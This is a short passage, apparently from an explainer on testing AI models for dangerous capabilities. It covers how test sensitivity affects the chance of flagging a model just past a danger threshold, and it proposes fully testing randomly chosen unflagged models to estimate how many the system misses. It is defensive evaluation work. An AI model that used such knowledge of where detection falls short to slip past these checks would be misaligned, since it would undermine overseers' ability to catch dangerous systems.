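For a system one unit past the threshold, the chance falls from 37% to 5% as sensitivity rises from 1 to 3. Only tests that can detect danger above the threshold count toward this sensitivity. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe abilities.

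Testers could run some of these full tests on randomly chosen models that triggered no alarm. This is the only direct way to find out how many dangerous models the system misses. If 5% of those models were dangerous, testing 20 of them would give a 64% chance of finding at least one.
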